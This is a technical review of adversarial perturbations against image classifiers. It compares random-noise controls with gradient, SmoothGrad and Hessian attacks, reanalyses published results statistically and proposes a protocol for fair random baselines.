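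Ford and colleagues then tested this prediction on five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies produced an error and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest departures came from a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. For many images, PGD found this network's errors further away than the formula predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true boundary may be closer than the measured distances suggest.

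The relation applies to one rival class at a time. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". By the formula, the boundary with that class is 0.246 from the original photograph, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack, which could aim for any class, found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the formula's distance for the poodle class.

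A theorem about Gaussian distributions covers boundaries of any shape. If the network misclassifies a share q of the noisy copies, with q below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(q) of an error. For example, if random steps of size 1 cause an error on a CIFAR-10 image 1% of the time, at least half of the images reached by such steps are within about 0.042 of an error. For a given error rate under noise, a flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as possible, and the five networks were close to this limit. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies and doesn't bound the distance from the original image to an error.

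Ford and colleagues also found that an MNIST network with adversarial training resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better under noise, because its boundaries are far from flat. The link between noise and attacks holds empirically for many networks but not all, so researchers have to check it for each new one.

Noise was also useful for testing defences. Several published ImageNet defences had appeared to stop attacks only because they made the gradients useless. Ford and colleagues found that none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A random perturbation doesn't use gradients, so hiding them doesn't weaken it.

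### The first noise controls

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and tested whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, with Gaussian noise as a reference. For three small MNIST networks, the adversarial test images typically differed from the originals by about 0.06 per pixel, or about 1.7 in L2. Each network misclassified all of the images made for it. Gaussian noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, compared with 2.0% to 2.1% on unaltered images.

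Adversarial images made for a network trained on one half of the data fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.1% to 8.2% of the time, but that is still two to four times the error rate under noise. Szegedy and colleagues also tested noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the size of the adversarial perturbations. This noise made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

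With 784 pixels, random steps of this size would rarely cross a flat boundary, even one with a huge region of errors behind it. The failure of noise therefore doesn't favor Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples might lie in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds over this simpler explanation. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued against pockets. They moved an image along one adversarial direction, found errors over long unbroken ranges of step sizes, and concluded that the direction matters more than the exact point.

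*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes trying to restore the correct class by adding Gaussian noise or blur to adversarial images, with little success. A flat boundary would also produce this result for noise. If an attack has moved an image just across such a boundary, a random step brings it back less than half of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training their MNIST network on FGSM images cut its error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same L∞ size, and the error stayed at 86.2% for noise of ±ε in every pixel and 90.4% for noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. They explained that such noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so noisy training images are often no harder than clean ones. Ford and colleagues later got moderate gains against small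 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by training with Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of up to 0.4 per pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at that upper limit has a length of about 22, enough to cross a flat boundary at distance 0.5 in about one draw in ten.

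## The experiment that compares gradient, smoothed, Hessian and random attacks

Torop and colleagues ran six attribution attacks and a random control at five step sizes on each of three datasets. Every attribution attack changed far more predictions than the random control. Smoothing the classifier made the gradient attack clearly more effective, especially at larger step sizes. Adding a Hessian usually changed a few more predictions, but it made the SmoothGrad attack less effective at the largest step size on CIFAR-10.

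### Networks, images and attacks

Torop and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with layers of 500, 300, 250, 250 and 250 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and attacked 400 test images from each dataset. They trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked 200 test images. None of the networks had a defence against attacks.

Every attack took a single step to lower the softmax probability of the predicted class. Three attacks used only a gradient: the raw input gradient, SmoothGrad or the SoftPlus gradient. The other three each combined one of these gradients with its Hessian.

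The smoothed attacks have a smoothing level, set by the noise variance σ² for Gaussian smoothing and by β for SoftPlus. Torop and colleagues chose it separately for every attack, dataset and size by testing a list of values on held-out images and keeping the one that changed the most predictions. They used 200 held-out images for each greyscale dataset and 50 for CIFAR-10. They tried 28 noise levels and 46 values of β for the greyscale datasets, and 13 noise levels and 16 values of β for CIFAR-10. The raw gradient has no smoothing level to tune, so its attack used the same direction at all five sizes.

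The table gives post-attack agreement in percent for eight of the fifteen combinations of dataset and size. Lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.50 | MNIST, 0.75 | MNIST, 1.75 | Fashion, 0.50 | Fashion, 1.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad + SmoothHess | 80.3 | 48.0 | 2.0 | 46.8 | 3.5 | 62.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
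| SmoothGrad | 81.8 | 48.8 | 2.8 | 49.3 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| SoftPlus gradient + Hessian | 81.8 | 51.5 | 7.5 | 51.0 | 5.3 | 64.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| SoftPlus gradient | 82.3 | 53.8 | 5.0 | 51.5 | 7.8 | 66.5 | 29.5 | 8.5 |
| Raw gradient + Hessian | 81.8 | 55.3 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 9.5 | 68.0 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Raw gradient | 82.8 | 56.0 | 8.8 | 52.3 | 11.0 | 69.0 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Random | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |

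On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.4, random steps changed 3 of the 200 predictions, the raw gradient changed 132, SmoothGrad changed 166, and SmoothGrad combined with SmoothHess changed 170. Most of the effect therefore comes from using a gradient at all, while smoothing adds a moderate amount and the Hessian adds very little.

Torop and colleagues report no error bars or significance tests for these attacks. The image counts, p-values and smoothing radii that follow are new calculations from their published figures. Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two attacks were equally strong.

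### Attributions against random directions

The gap between the attributions and the random control is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is narrowest on MNIST at ε = 0.25, where the raw gradient changed 27 of 400 predictions and the random steps changed one. Even if the gradient attack failed on the one image where the random steps succeeded, the p-value is about one in five million. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, the raw gradient changed 62 predictions and the random steps changed none.

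Random steps change fewer predictions than raw gradient steps even when the random steps are much longer. On CIFAR-10, random steps of size 1.0 changed 7 predictions, while raw gradient steps a tenth as long changed 62. On Fashion-MNIST, where random steps did best, random steps of size 1.75 changed 25 of 400 predictions, while raw gradient steps a seventh as long changed 79.

Torop and colleagues don't state how many random vectors they drew per image. If they drew one, a count like 7 in 200 is uncertain by several images, but the gaps are much too large for this to matter.

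### Smoothed against raw gradients

SmoothGrad and the SoftPlus gradient each beat the raw gradient in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack size and tied in the other. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's lead grew with the size of the attack, from 8 images at ε = 0.1 to 19, 27, 34 and then 43 at ε = 1.0. One would expect this if the raw gradient describes the classifier only very close to the image.

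The larger leads are statistically significant. At ε = 1.0, SmoothGrad changed every prediction, including those for the 43 images on which the other attack failed. At ε = 0.4, the p-value depends on how many images both attacks succeeded on, but it is at most about 0.001. The 8-image lead at ε = 0.1 could be chance.

Some of SmoothGrad's benefit may come from the softmax rather than from a better description of the network. If a prediction is so confident that its gradient rounds to zero, the raw attack fails at every size, while some noisy copies of the image may still have a useful gradient. All such images must be among the raw attack's failures at the largest size. On CIFAR-10 there were 43 of these failures, so rounding could account for SmoothGrad's whole lead at ε = 0.4. On Fashion-MNIST there were only 10, but SmoothGrad led by 28 images at ε = 1.25, so smoothing must also help in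 some other way, at least on that dataset.

The kind of smoothing mattered more than the Hessian did. SmoothGrad alone beat the combined SoftPlus gradient and Hessian in 11 of the 15 combinations, tied in two and lost in two. SoftPlus had at least as many candidate settings, so a shorter search doesn't explain its weaker results.

### What the Hessian adds

Torop and colleagues describe SmoothGrad combined with SmoothHess as the most powerful attack everywhere except on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.0. It ranked first alone in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack size and tied for first in three. But most of its wins over SmoothGrad were by only a few images, since one image accounts for 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on the other datasets. The next table shows how many more predictions changed when the attack included a Hessian, with the five sizes in increasing order. A negative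 number means that fewer changed.

| Dataset | SmoothHess added to SmoothGrad | SoftPlus Hessian added to SoftPlus gradient | Raw Hessian added to raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (400 images) | 1, 6, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 9, 2, −10 | 1, 4, 3, −2, −12 |
| Fashion-MNIST (400 images) | 0, 10, 5, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 8, 10, 1 | 1, 9, 6, 6, 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (200 images) | 5, 7, 2, 4, −9 | 4, 11, 10, 12, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 3, −1 |

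Judging whether a gain of a few images is real requires knowing which predictions each attack changed. On MNIST at ε = 0.50, SmoothGrad left 327 predictions unchanged, and adding SmoothHess reduced this to 321. If the second-order attack changed every prediction that SmoothGrad changed and six more, the p-value is 0.03. If it changed 26 that SmoothGrad missed and missed 20 that SmoothGrad changed, the p-value is 0.46. Both cases produce the same two percentages. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, needs only the number of images that each attack changed and the other missed, but Torop and colleagues don't tabulate these two counts for each comparison.

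Without those counts, we can still test the best case for the Hessian by assuming that SmoothHess never fails where SmoothGrad succeeds. Even then, only three of SmoothHess's twelve gains are significant at the usual 5% level: the 6 images on MNIST, the 10 on Fashion-MNIST and the 7 on CIFAR-10. The 10-image gain would stay significant if SmoothGrad succeeded where SmoothHess failed on up to five images, and the 7-image gain if that happened on at most one.

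SmoothHess does better in twelve comparisons, ties in two and does worse in one. This consistency is some evidence of a small real benefit, but weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because each dataset contributes one network and the same images at every size.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the Hessian, because each attack had its own noise level. The two attacks used the same noise, and so the same expected gradient, in only four of the 15 combinations. In those four, the Hessian gained 1 and 6 images on MNIST, 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10.

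The cleanest evidence that adding the Hessian helps comes from SoftPlus on CIFAR-10. Tuning chose the same β with and without the Hessian at all five attack sizes, so the gradients were identical, and adding the Hessian changed the predictions for a net 4, 11, 10, 12 and 2 more images. The gain of 12 would be statistically significant even if the attack without the Hessian had changed nine predictions that the attack with it did not. The gradient attack was also weaker with SoftPlus, which left more predictions for the Hessian to change.

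The raw Hessian made little difference, never more than 3 percentage points. This fits the formula for ReLU networks, in which all the curvature of the softmax probability comes from the softmax itself. Torop and colleagues conclude that the raw Hessian generally made the attack more effective. It did in 11 of the 15 combinations, but mostly by only a few images.

### The reversal on CIFAR-10

At ε = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the attack using SmoothGrad alone changed all 200 predictions, while the attack with SmoothHess left nine unchanged. The two attacks therefore differed only on those nine images. This is the only difference between them for which the percentages determine the paired outcome. The p-value is 0.004, or about 0.05 after correcting for having picked this comparison from the 13 that weren't ties. The effect may be real, but nine images are not much evidence for a theory.

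Torop and colleagues suggest that the network's behavior over such a large area is highly complex, so higher-order terms make the attack worse. The other rows partly support this. Adding a Hessian reduced the number of changed predictions in five of the 45 comparisons, all at the largest or second-largest size. Curvature matters more in longer steps, so an error in the Hessian does the most harm there. However, adding the SoftPlus Hessian still changed two more predictions on the same network at the same size, so complexity alone doesn't explain why SmoothHess did worse.

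The tuning is another possible cause. SmoothGrad used a noise variance of 0.003 at this size, while the combined attack used 0.00075 for both its gradient and its Hessian. Nobody has reported how SmoothGrad alone does at 0.00075, and it might have left more than nine predictions unchanged. If so, the Hessian helped and the lower noise weakened the combined attack. The combined attack could have used 0.003 too, but 50 held-out images are too few to choose reliably between such strong attacks. A setting that leaves 4.5% of predictions unchanged on average would leave none of 50 unchanged about one time in ten.

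Sampling error in the Hessian could also contribute. Torop and colleagues don't state how many noisy copies they used per image, so the size of this error is unknown. The optimiser selects the direction of lowest estimated curvature, which may partly reflect sampling noise. The doubled Hessian in the printed pseudocode is an unlikely cause, because doubling would have cancelled the large benefit of the Hessian in the paper's separate test of average fit.

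Restricting the second-order steps to the leading eigenvectors should hurt most at small sizes, so the restriction alone doesn't explain a loss that appears only at the largest size.

Running SmoothGrad with and without SmoothHess at every noise level, on the same images, would separate most of these explanations.

### Smoothing that reaches beyond the attack

Gaussian noise puts most noisy copies at a distance of about σ√d from the image. At every noise level that tuning selected, this distance is larger than the attack size ε. The table gives the distance for the smallest, an intermediate and the largest attack size, with its ratio to ε in brackets.

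| Dataset | ε | Radius for SmoothGrad | Radius for SmoothGrad + SmoothHess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.89 (3.5) | 0.89 (3.5) |
| MNIST | 0.75 | 3.96 (5.3) | 4.85 (6.5) |
| MNIST | 1.75 | 7.92 (4.5) | 10.84 (6.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 1.98 (7.9) | 0.89 (3.5) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.75 | 7.92 (10.6) | 4.85 (6.5) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.75 | 15.34 (8.8) | 4.85 (2.8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.39 (3.9) | 0.39 (3.9) |
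| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 1.52 (3.8) | 1.11 (2.8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 3.04 (3.0) | 1.52 (1.5) |

Over all 30 tuned settings, the ratio runs from 1.5 to 11.2, and in 26 of them it is above 3.

The lists of candidate values partly explain this. A radius equal to ε requires σ² = ε²/d, which was below the lowest value Torop and colleagues tried at the three smallest sizes on every dataset. In five settings tuning selected that lowest value, so even less noise might have worked better. At the two largest sizes the lists extended down to ε²/d, but tuning still selected more noise in all 12 cases.

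One likely reason is that a typical noisy copy is only σ away from the image along the attack direction, and σ was between 3% and 40% of ε in the tuned settings. To sample the network a full ε along the attack, an attacker would need σ to be about as large as ε, but the noisy copies would then lie ε√d from the image and look nothing like it. The selected noise levels may be a compromise between sampling far enough along the attack and keeping the copies close to the image.

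The softmax may also make stronger noise more effective. When a prediction is confident, the gradient of its probability is very small, so the average gradient depends mostly on noisy copies near a decision boundary, and stronger noise can produce more of them. If this explanation is right, smoothing should help less when the attack targets the margin between two logits. Torop and colleagues attacked only the softmax probability, so their results don't test this.

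Larger attacks usually worked best with more smoothing. The second-order attack used less noise than SmoothGrad in nine of the 15 combinations and more in only two, perhaps because its Hessian already accounts for some of the curvature that SmoothGrad has to average out. The chosen noise level sometimes varied erratically with ε, though. For the second-order attack on Fashion-MNIST, the variance went from 0.001 to 0.04, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.03 as ε grew, which suggests that several noise levels did about equally well on the held-out images.

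### Small networks and no known replication

The results come from three small, undefended networks, one per dataset. In the closer comparisons, only a few images separate the attacks, and a different training run could shift the results by more than that. The attacks take only one step, so they don't measure how robust the networks are. Torop and colleagues don't give the pixel scale or mention clipping attacked images to the valid range. The missing scale doesn't affect comparisons within their table, but it makes their values of ε hard to compare with those of other studies.

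The samples are probably small because the Hessian takes so much computation. On CIFAR-10, tuning alone required 650 matrices of 3,072 × 3,072 entries, one for each of 50 images at each of 13 noise levels, and the test required up to 800 more. Torop and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that this computation grows as d².

Newer networks may have a useful Hessian without smoothing. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth alternatives to ReLU as the norm in modern architectures, and four of the six image networks it evaluates use them throughout. The logits of such networks have nonzero second derivatives, so a raw Hessian could work better there than in this experiment. But in the closest evidence, an attack by Yao and colleagues on two networks with smooth activations, the Hessian also made little difference to the first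 step.

No published work seems to have replicated the attack comparison, on these networks or on larger ones. Later work has mostly used input Hessians for other purposes. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025), a framework for explaining models through their derivatives, mentions SmoothHess only as a method that users could plug in. Mehrotra and colleagues judged their maps of interacting pixels by how sparse they were and how faithfully they reflected the model's decisions. *SORA* (2026) uses second-order attacks to train networks rather than to test an attribution.

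Granziol came closest to a test with a known answer. He measured how closely the leading eigenvectors of the loss Hessian, averaged over a dataset, aligned with the trigger planted in the training images. A similar method, which avoids storing the full matrix, could make the attack comparison feasible on larger images.

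## How to sample the random control fairly

A "random perturbation" can be a single draw or the best of thousands, and it can be white noise or a pattern of stripes. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) recorded error rates from 27% to 94% on one ImageNet network with the L∞ size fixed, when only the number and kind of random patterns varied.

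### One draw or the best of many

If each random draw changes an image's prediction with probability p, testing one draw per image estimates the average of p over the images. Counting an image as changed when any of N independent draws succeeds instead estimates the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This turns the control into a search, though a weak one, because no draw uses the earlier results. To first order, the best of 10,000 draws on a CIFAR-10 image typically lowers the output by only 7% as much as the gradient attack does.

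Co and colleagues measured the effect of a single random draw and of a search over many draws. They added each of 10,000 random sign patterns to 5,000 ImageNet images, moving every colour value up or down by 16/255. Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered images. The median pattern raised this to 27.0%, and no pattern raised it above 27.9%. For 46.8% of the images, at least one of the 10,000 patterns produced an error. A single draw therefore added about 5 percentage points to the error rate, while searching all 10,000 patterns for each image added about 25.

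Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, ran the same kind of search with much larger noise. They split three small-image datasets into pairs of classes and trained a network on each pair. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks with all 1,000 classes. For each correctly classified image, they tried 256 step sizes up to 5 along the normalised gradient of the loss and recorded the smallest that caused an error. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that size. The table shows the share of attackable test images whose predicted class changed under at least one of the 2,000 perturbations. For the small-image datasets, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

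| Dataset | Attackable along the gradient | Random, 2 times the size | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

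At the same size as the gradient attack, the random search changed at most 0.26% of the attackable test images for any pair of CIFAR-10 classes.

The rates at ten times the size overstate how often random noise changes a prediction. Of the 2,000 draws at that size, 83 changed the prediction for one photograph of a cat and only 4 changed it for one of an aeroplane, but both images count as changed. A single draw would have left the aeroplane's prediction unchanged 99.8% of the time.

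The CIFAR-10 figure of 40.6% is also far higher than a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. Sutton and colleagues proved a bound that implies a draw ten times as long as that distance would cross the boundary at most about once in ten million tries, so 2,000 draws should succeed on at most one image in 5,000. But the measured distance is only the length of a successful step along one gradient, and the nearest boundary may be closer. If a flat boundary lay at 0.6 times that length, 2,000 draws would succeed more often than not. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the boundary would have to lie at less than a tenth of that length for the same success rate, which may be why the ImageNet rates are so low. Curved boundaries could also contribute. Multiples of "the smallest attack" therefore depend on how well the attack found the smallest perturbation.

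An attribution attack tries one direction per image, so the appropriate control is the average result over single random draws. The best of N draws shows whether random sampling can find a vulnerability at all, and it should have its own column, with N stated.

### Equal size in which norm

For images, sampling the noise from inside an L2 ball instead of on its surface makes almost no difference, but under an L∞ limit, how the noise is distributed within the allowed range matters. The table compares three perturbations whose largest change to any value is about ε and lists their L2 lengths as shares of the maximum, ε√d.

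| Perturbation | 32 × 32 colour | 224 × 224 colour |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs, ±ε in every value | 100% | 100% |
| Each value uniform between −ε and ε | 58% | 58% |
| Gaussian direction, scaled until its largest entry is ε | about 27% | about 22% |

A Gaussian direction is a poor control under an L∞ limit because its most extreme entry determines how far all the others can be scaled. Random signs are the natural control for FGSM, and a Gaussian direction of the same L2 length is the control for the L2-normalised gradient attack.

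If perturbations have the same L2 length, the choice among common kinds of pixel noise probably matters little. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) added noise to adversarial images to see how often it restored the correct class. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and several kinds of compression restored it at similar rates for the same L2 size. They measured how well noise undoes an attack, so their results are only indirect evidence about noise as a control.

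### What clipping does to size and direction

Clipping the altered image to the valid pixel range shortens the perturbation. If four fifths of an image's pixels are black and clipping affects no others, white noise keeps about 77% of its length, because clipping undoes about half of the changes to black pixels. A gradient step may lose more or less than this, so two perturbations of equal length before clipping can have different lengths afterward.

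Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact remedy. They look for the multiplier η that makes the clipped perturbation exactly ε long:

‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖₂ = ε

Let rᵢ be the room pixel i has left in the direction of δᵢ. The squared length after clipping is Σᵢ min(η²δᵢ², rᵢ²). Each pixel's term grows linearly with η² until the pixel reaches its limit. The algorithm sorts the pixels by the value of η² at which they reach their limits and finds the segment where the sum equals ε², so it doesn't need trial and error.

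For example, take pixels (0.9, 0.5), the direction (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.5. The unclipped step is (0.3, 0.4), but the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping shortens the step to 0.41. Solving 0.01 + 0.64η² = 0.25 gives η = 0.61 and a clipped step of (0.1, 0.49), which has the required length of 0.5.

Clipping the noise to the valid pixel range changes its direction, which can make the control less random. On a completely black image, clipped noise can only brighten pixels. Its cosine with a uniform brightening is about 0.56, whereas for unclipped noise on an MNIST-sized image it is typically 1/28. Every clipped draw therefore shares a large brightening component, which rescaling doesn't remove. Most MNIST pixels are black, so it would be worth testing a uniform brightening of the same size alongside the random control.

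Papers handle clipping differently. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares several kinds of noise on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at equal size before clipping. One kind changes only the singular values of the image matrix, so it doesn't change blank rows and columns, while independent pixel noise covers the whole background. Clipping probably shrinks the two by different amounts. Sutton and colleagues clipped images for display but not for classification. At ten times the attack size, one perturbation of the cat photograph changed a colour value by 1.83, nearly twice the valid range, so some of the inputs their networks classified were not valid images.

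### Random patterns with structure

In white noise, each pixel's value is independent of the others. Perlin noise, which graphics programmers use to generate textures, varies smoothly because it interpolates between random values on a grid. Co and colleagues passed Perlin noise through a sine function to produce bands and drew 1,000 patterns with random settings for four parameters. Generating these patterns requires no information about the network or the image.

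The median Perlin pattern made Inception v3 misclassify 57.7% of the images, and the strongest reached 73.2%. The Perlin patterns' advantage over random signs isn't due to their size, because random-sign patterns have the greatest L2 length the limit allows. Inception v3 misclassified 93.6% of the images under at least one of the 1,000 Perlin patterns. For VGG-19 the figure was 98.3%, compared with 57.1% for ten times as many random-sign patterns. An adversarially trained network failed on 79.4% of images, compared with 37.5% for random signs.

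Smooth noise can also be stronger at equal L2 size. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) drew random directions using only an image's lowest frequencies, which are the slow variations across it. On 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, noise confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each image axis worked best, and noise using all frequencies worked worst.

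Guo and colleagues' restriction to low frequencies cuts the number of dimensions from 150,528 to 2,352, a factor of 64. To first order, random noise of length ε in a subspace of dimension k has a typical effect of ε‖g_S‖/√k, where g_S is the part of the gradient g inside the subspace. White noise of the same length in all d dimensions has a typical effect of ε‖g‖/√d. The restricted noise therefore has the larger effect when the subspace contains more than k/d, here 1/64, of the gradient's squared length. Guo and colleagues' optimised attack inside the subspace succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 1.6 times as long as those of the unrestricted attack. If the boundary were flat, this would mean low-frequency noise is about five times as effective as white noise of the same length.

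Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, varied which frequencies an optimised attack could use and found improvements only when the low ones were kept, so having fewer dimensions doesn't by itself explain the advantage. They also found that ImageNet defences based on adversarial training were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks.

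A network's sensitivity to low frequencies depends on how it was trained, though. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added single waves of fixed L2 length to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made networks much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

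*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that low-frequency, high-frequency and all-frequency noise each changed about half of the answers given by vision-language models, which take both images and text. This counts against a purely low-frequency explanation. But the paper's formula doesn't rescale the noise after filtering, so the three kinds may have had different sizes.

The effect of a structured direction also depends on the network's architecture. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested every frequency on a batch of images and chose the most damaging wave for each network. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 10/255, that one wave changed 51–82% of the predictions of four convolutional networks, while uniform noise changed 5–8%. Fully connected networks mostly had no such weak frequencies. Torop and colleagues used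 a convolutional network only for CIFAR-10, so a structured control would probably have narrowed their gap most on that dataset.

The claim that classifiers resist random perturbations is therefore reliable only for white noise of moderate size. Structured noise is random, but its designers chose its form using knowledge of what disturbs image networks. An attribution direction might disturb a network more than white noise does partly because it has a smooth or striped pattern that would disturb the network on any image.

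One can test whether an attribution's frequency content explains its success by drawing random noise with the same average strength at each frequency. Yin and colleagues built such noise to imitate fog, but training on it lowered accuracy on the most severe fog images from 74% to 46%, so it didn't reproduce everything about fog. Matching the frequencies therefore removes one explanation for an attribution's success but leaves others, such as where in the image the changes fall.

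### Random search is a different attack

Some of the strongest gradient-free attacks also use random steps, but they keep only the steps that work. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts with random vertical stripes for L∞ attacks. It then repeatedly changes a randomly placed square and keeps each change only if it lowers the margin of the correct class. The squares shrink during the search, and the usual limit is 10,000 queries to the network. It sometimes beat gradient-based attacks on standard benchmarks.

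Random search is much stronger when it keeps the steps that help. Against a linear classifier, for example, a search can start with random signs, flip one at a time, and keep each flip that lowers the margin. After trying each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image once, it has found the optimal sign attack. Independent draws would almost never find it, since there are 2³⁰⁷² combinations of signs.

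Random search can also use structured noise. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original by random steps, rejecting any that restore the correct class. Guo and colleagues restricted its steps to low frequencies, which cut the median number of queries to about 1,000, a quarter of what the original attack needed. *Guessing Smart* (2018) draws the steps from Perlin patterns. Both use structured noise because it probably contains more adversarial directions than Gaussian noise does.

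If random search succeeds, it shows that an attacker can use the network's outputs to find a nearby error. It isn't evidence about typical random directions, so the label "random attack" is too vague for a results table.

### A protocol for the comparison

1. Scale the attacks and the controls to the same size after clipping, and state the norm and the pixel scale. Use Gaussian directions for L2 and random signs for L∞.
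2. Test several sizes, and continue the control to larger ones than the attack. This shows how much longer a random step has to be to change as many predictions.
3. Draw fresh noise for each image, ideally 100 times or more, and report the average share of changed predictions. Compute the interval by resampling images, because draws on the same image share its distance from the boundary. With one draw on each of 200 images, seven changes give a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 7.0%, and no changes are still compatible with a rate of about 1.5%.
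4. Run every method on the same images, and publish the two counts that McNemar's test needs for each pair of methods.
5. Add a control with structure, such as noise matched to the attribution's frequencies.
6. Include a strong iterated attack, such as AutoAttack, at every size. If an attribution changes 60% of predictions, it matters whether the strongest attack changes 65% or 100%.
7. Give each method the same number of candidate settings on held-out images, and count its calls to the network. If SmoothGrad averages 50 gradients per image, report the best of at least 50 random draws next to the single-draw average.

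## Perturbations between random and adversarial

A random direction has only about 1/√d of the gradient attack's effect on the output, and most studies compare just these two extremes. Researchers can create intermediate perturbations by restricting an attack to a randomly chosen subspace of the image space or by tilting random noise towards an attack. Both methods measure how much adversarial information a mostly random perturbation needs before it changes the prediction.

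### Attacks inside a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) study what they call semi-random noise. They draw m random directions, which span a random m-dimensional subspace, and study the size of the smallest perturbation in that subspace that changes the predicted class. This is an ordinary attack when m equals the input dimension d, while at m = 1 the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line.

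If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image, the smallest such perturbation has a size of about

r√(d/m).

The best step in the subspace follows the gradient's projection onto it. If the projection is c times as long as the gradient, this step approaches the boundary c times as fast as a step along the full gradient. It therefore has to be r/c long, where r is the length needed along the full gradient. For a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, the projection has on average m/d of the gradient's squared length, so c is about √(m/d).

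If a CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0.05 from a flat boundary, a random step of size 1 crosses the boundary about once in 360 draws. An attacker who can choose any direction within a random subspace of 31 dimensions, 1% of the total, can reach the boundary with a step of about 0.5. With only eight random directions, trying each one forwards and backwards at size 1 finds a crossing about 4% of the time, while the best combination of the eight at the same size crosses about 47% of the time.

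When m is large, the required perturbation size varies little between random subspaces. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, 224 × 224 colour images and m = 1,505 (1% of d), the bounds from Fawzi and colleagues imply that the required size is between 9.2 and 11.0 times r with probability at least 98%. The bounds are very loose for a single random line, because the line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

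### When the boundary curves

Fawzi and colleagues also proved a result for curved boundaries. For each point on the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on that side. They define the curvature as 1/R, where R is the smallest radius of all these balls. The √(d/m) rule still holds, up to constant factors, if R is at least 5r·d/m times a factor that approaches 1 for large m.

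The condition has this form because the attack in the subspace moves nearly parallel to the boundary, over a distance of about r√(d/m). A sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R) over a sideways distance t, which gives r²d/(2Rm) when t is r√(d/m). This departure must be small compared with r, so R must be large compared with r·d/m. Smaller subspaces require flatter boundaries because the attack has to travel further.

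The condition is strict. In the CIFAR-10 example with m = 31, the balls need a radius of at least 25, nearly half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. The condition applies only to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes, not to the sharp corners where the boundaries of several classes meet.

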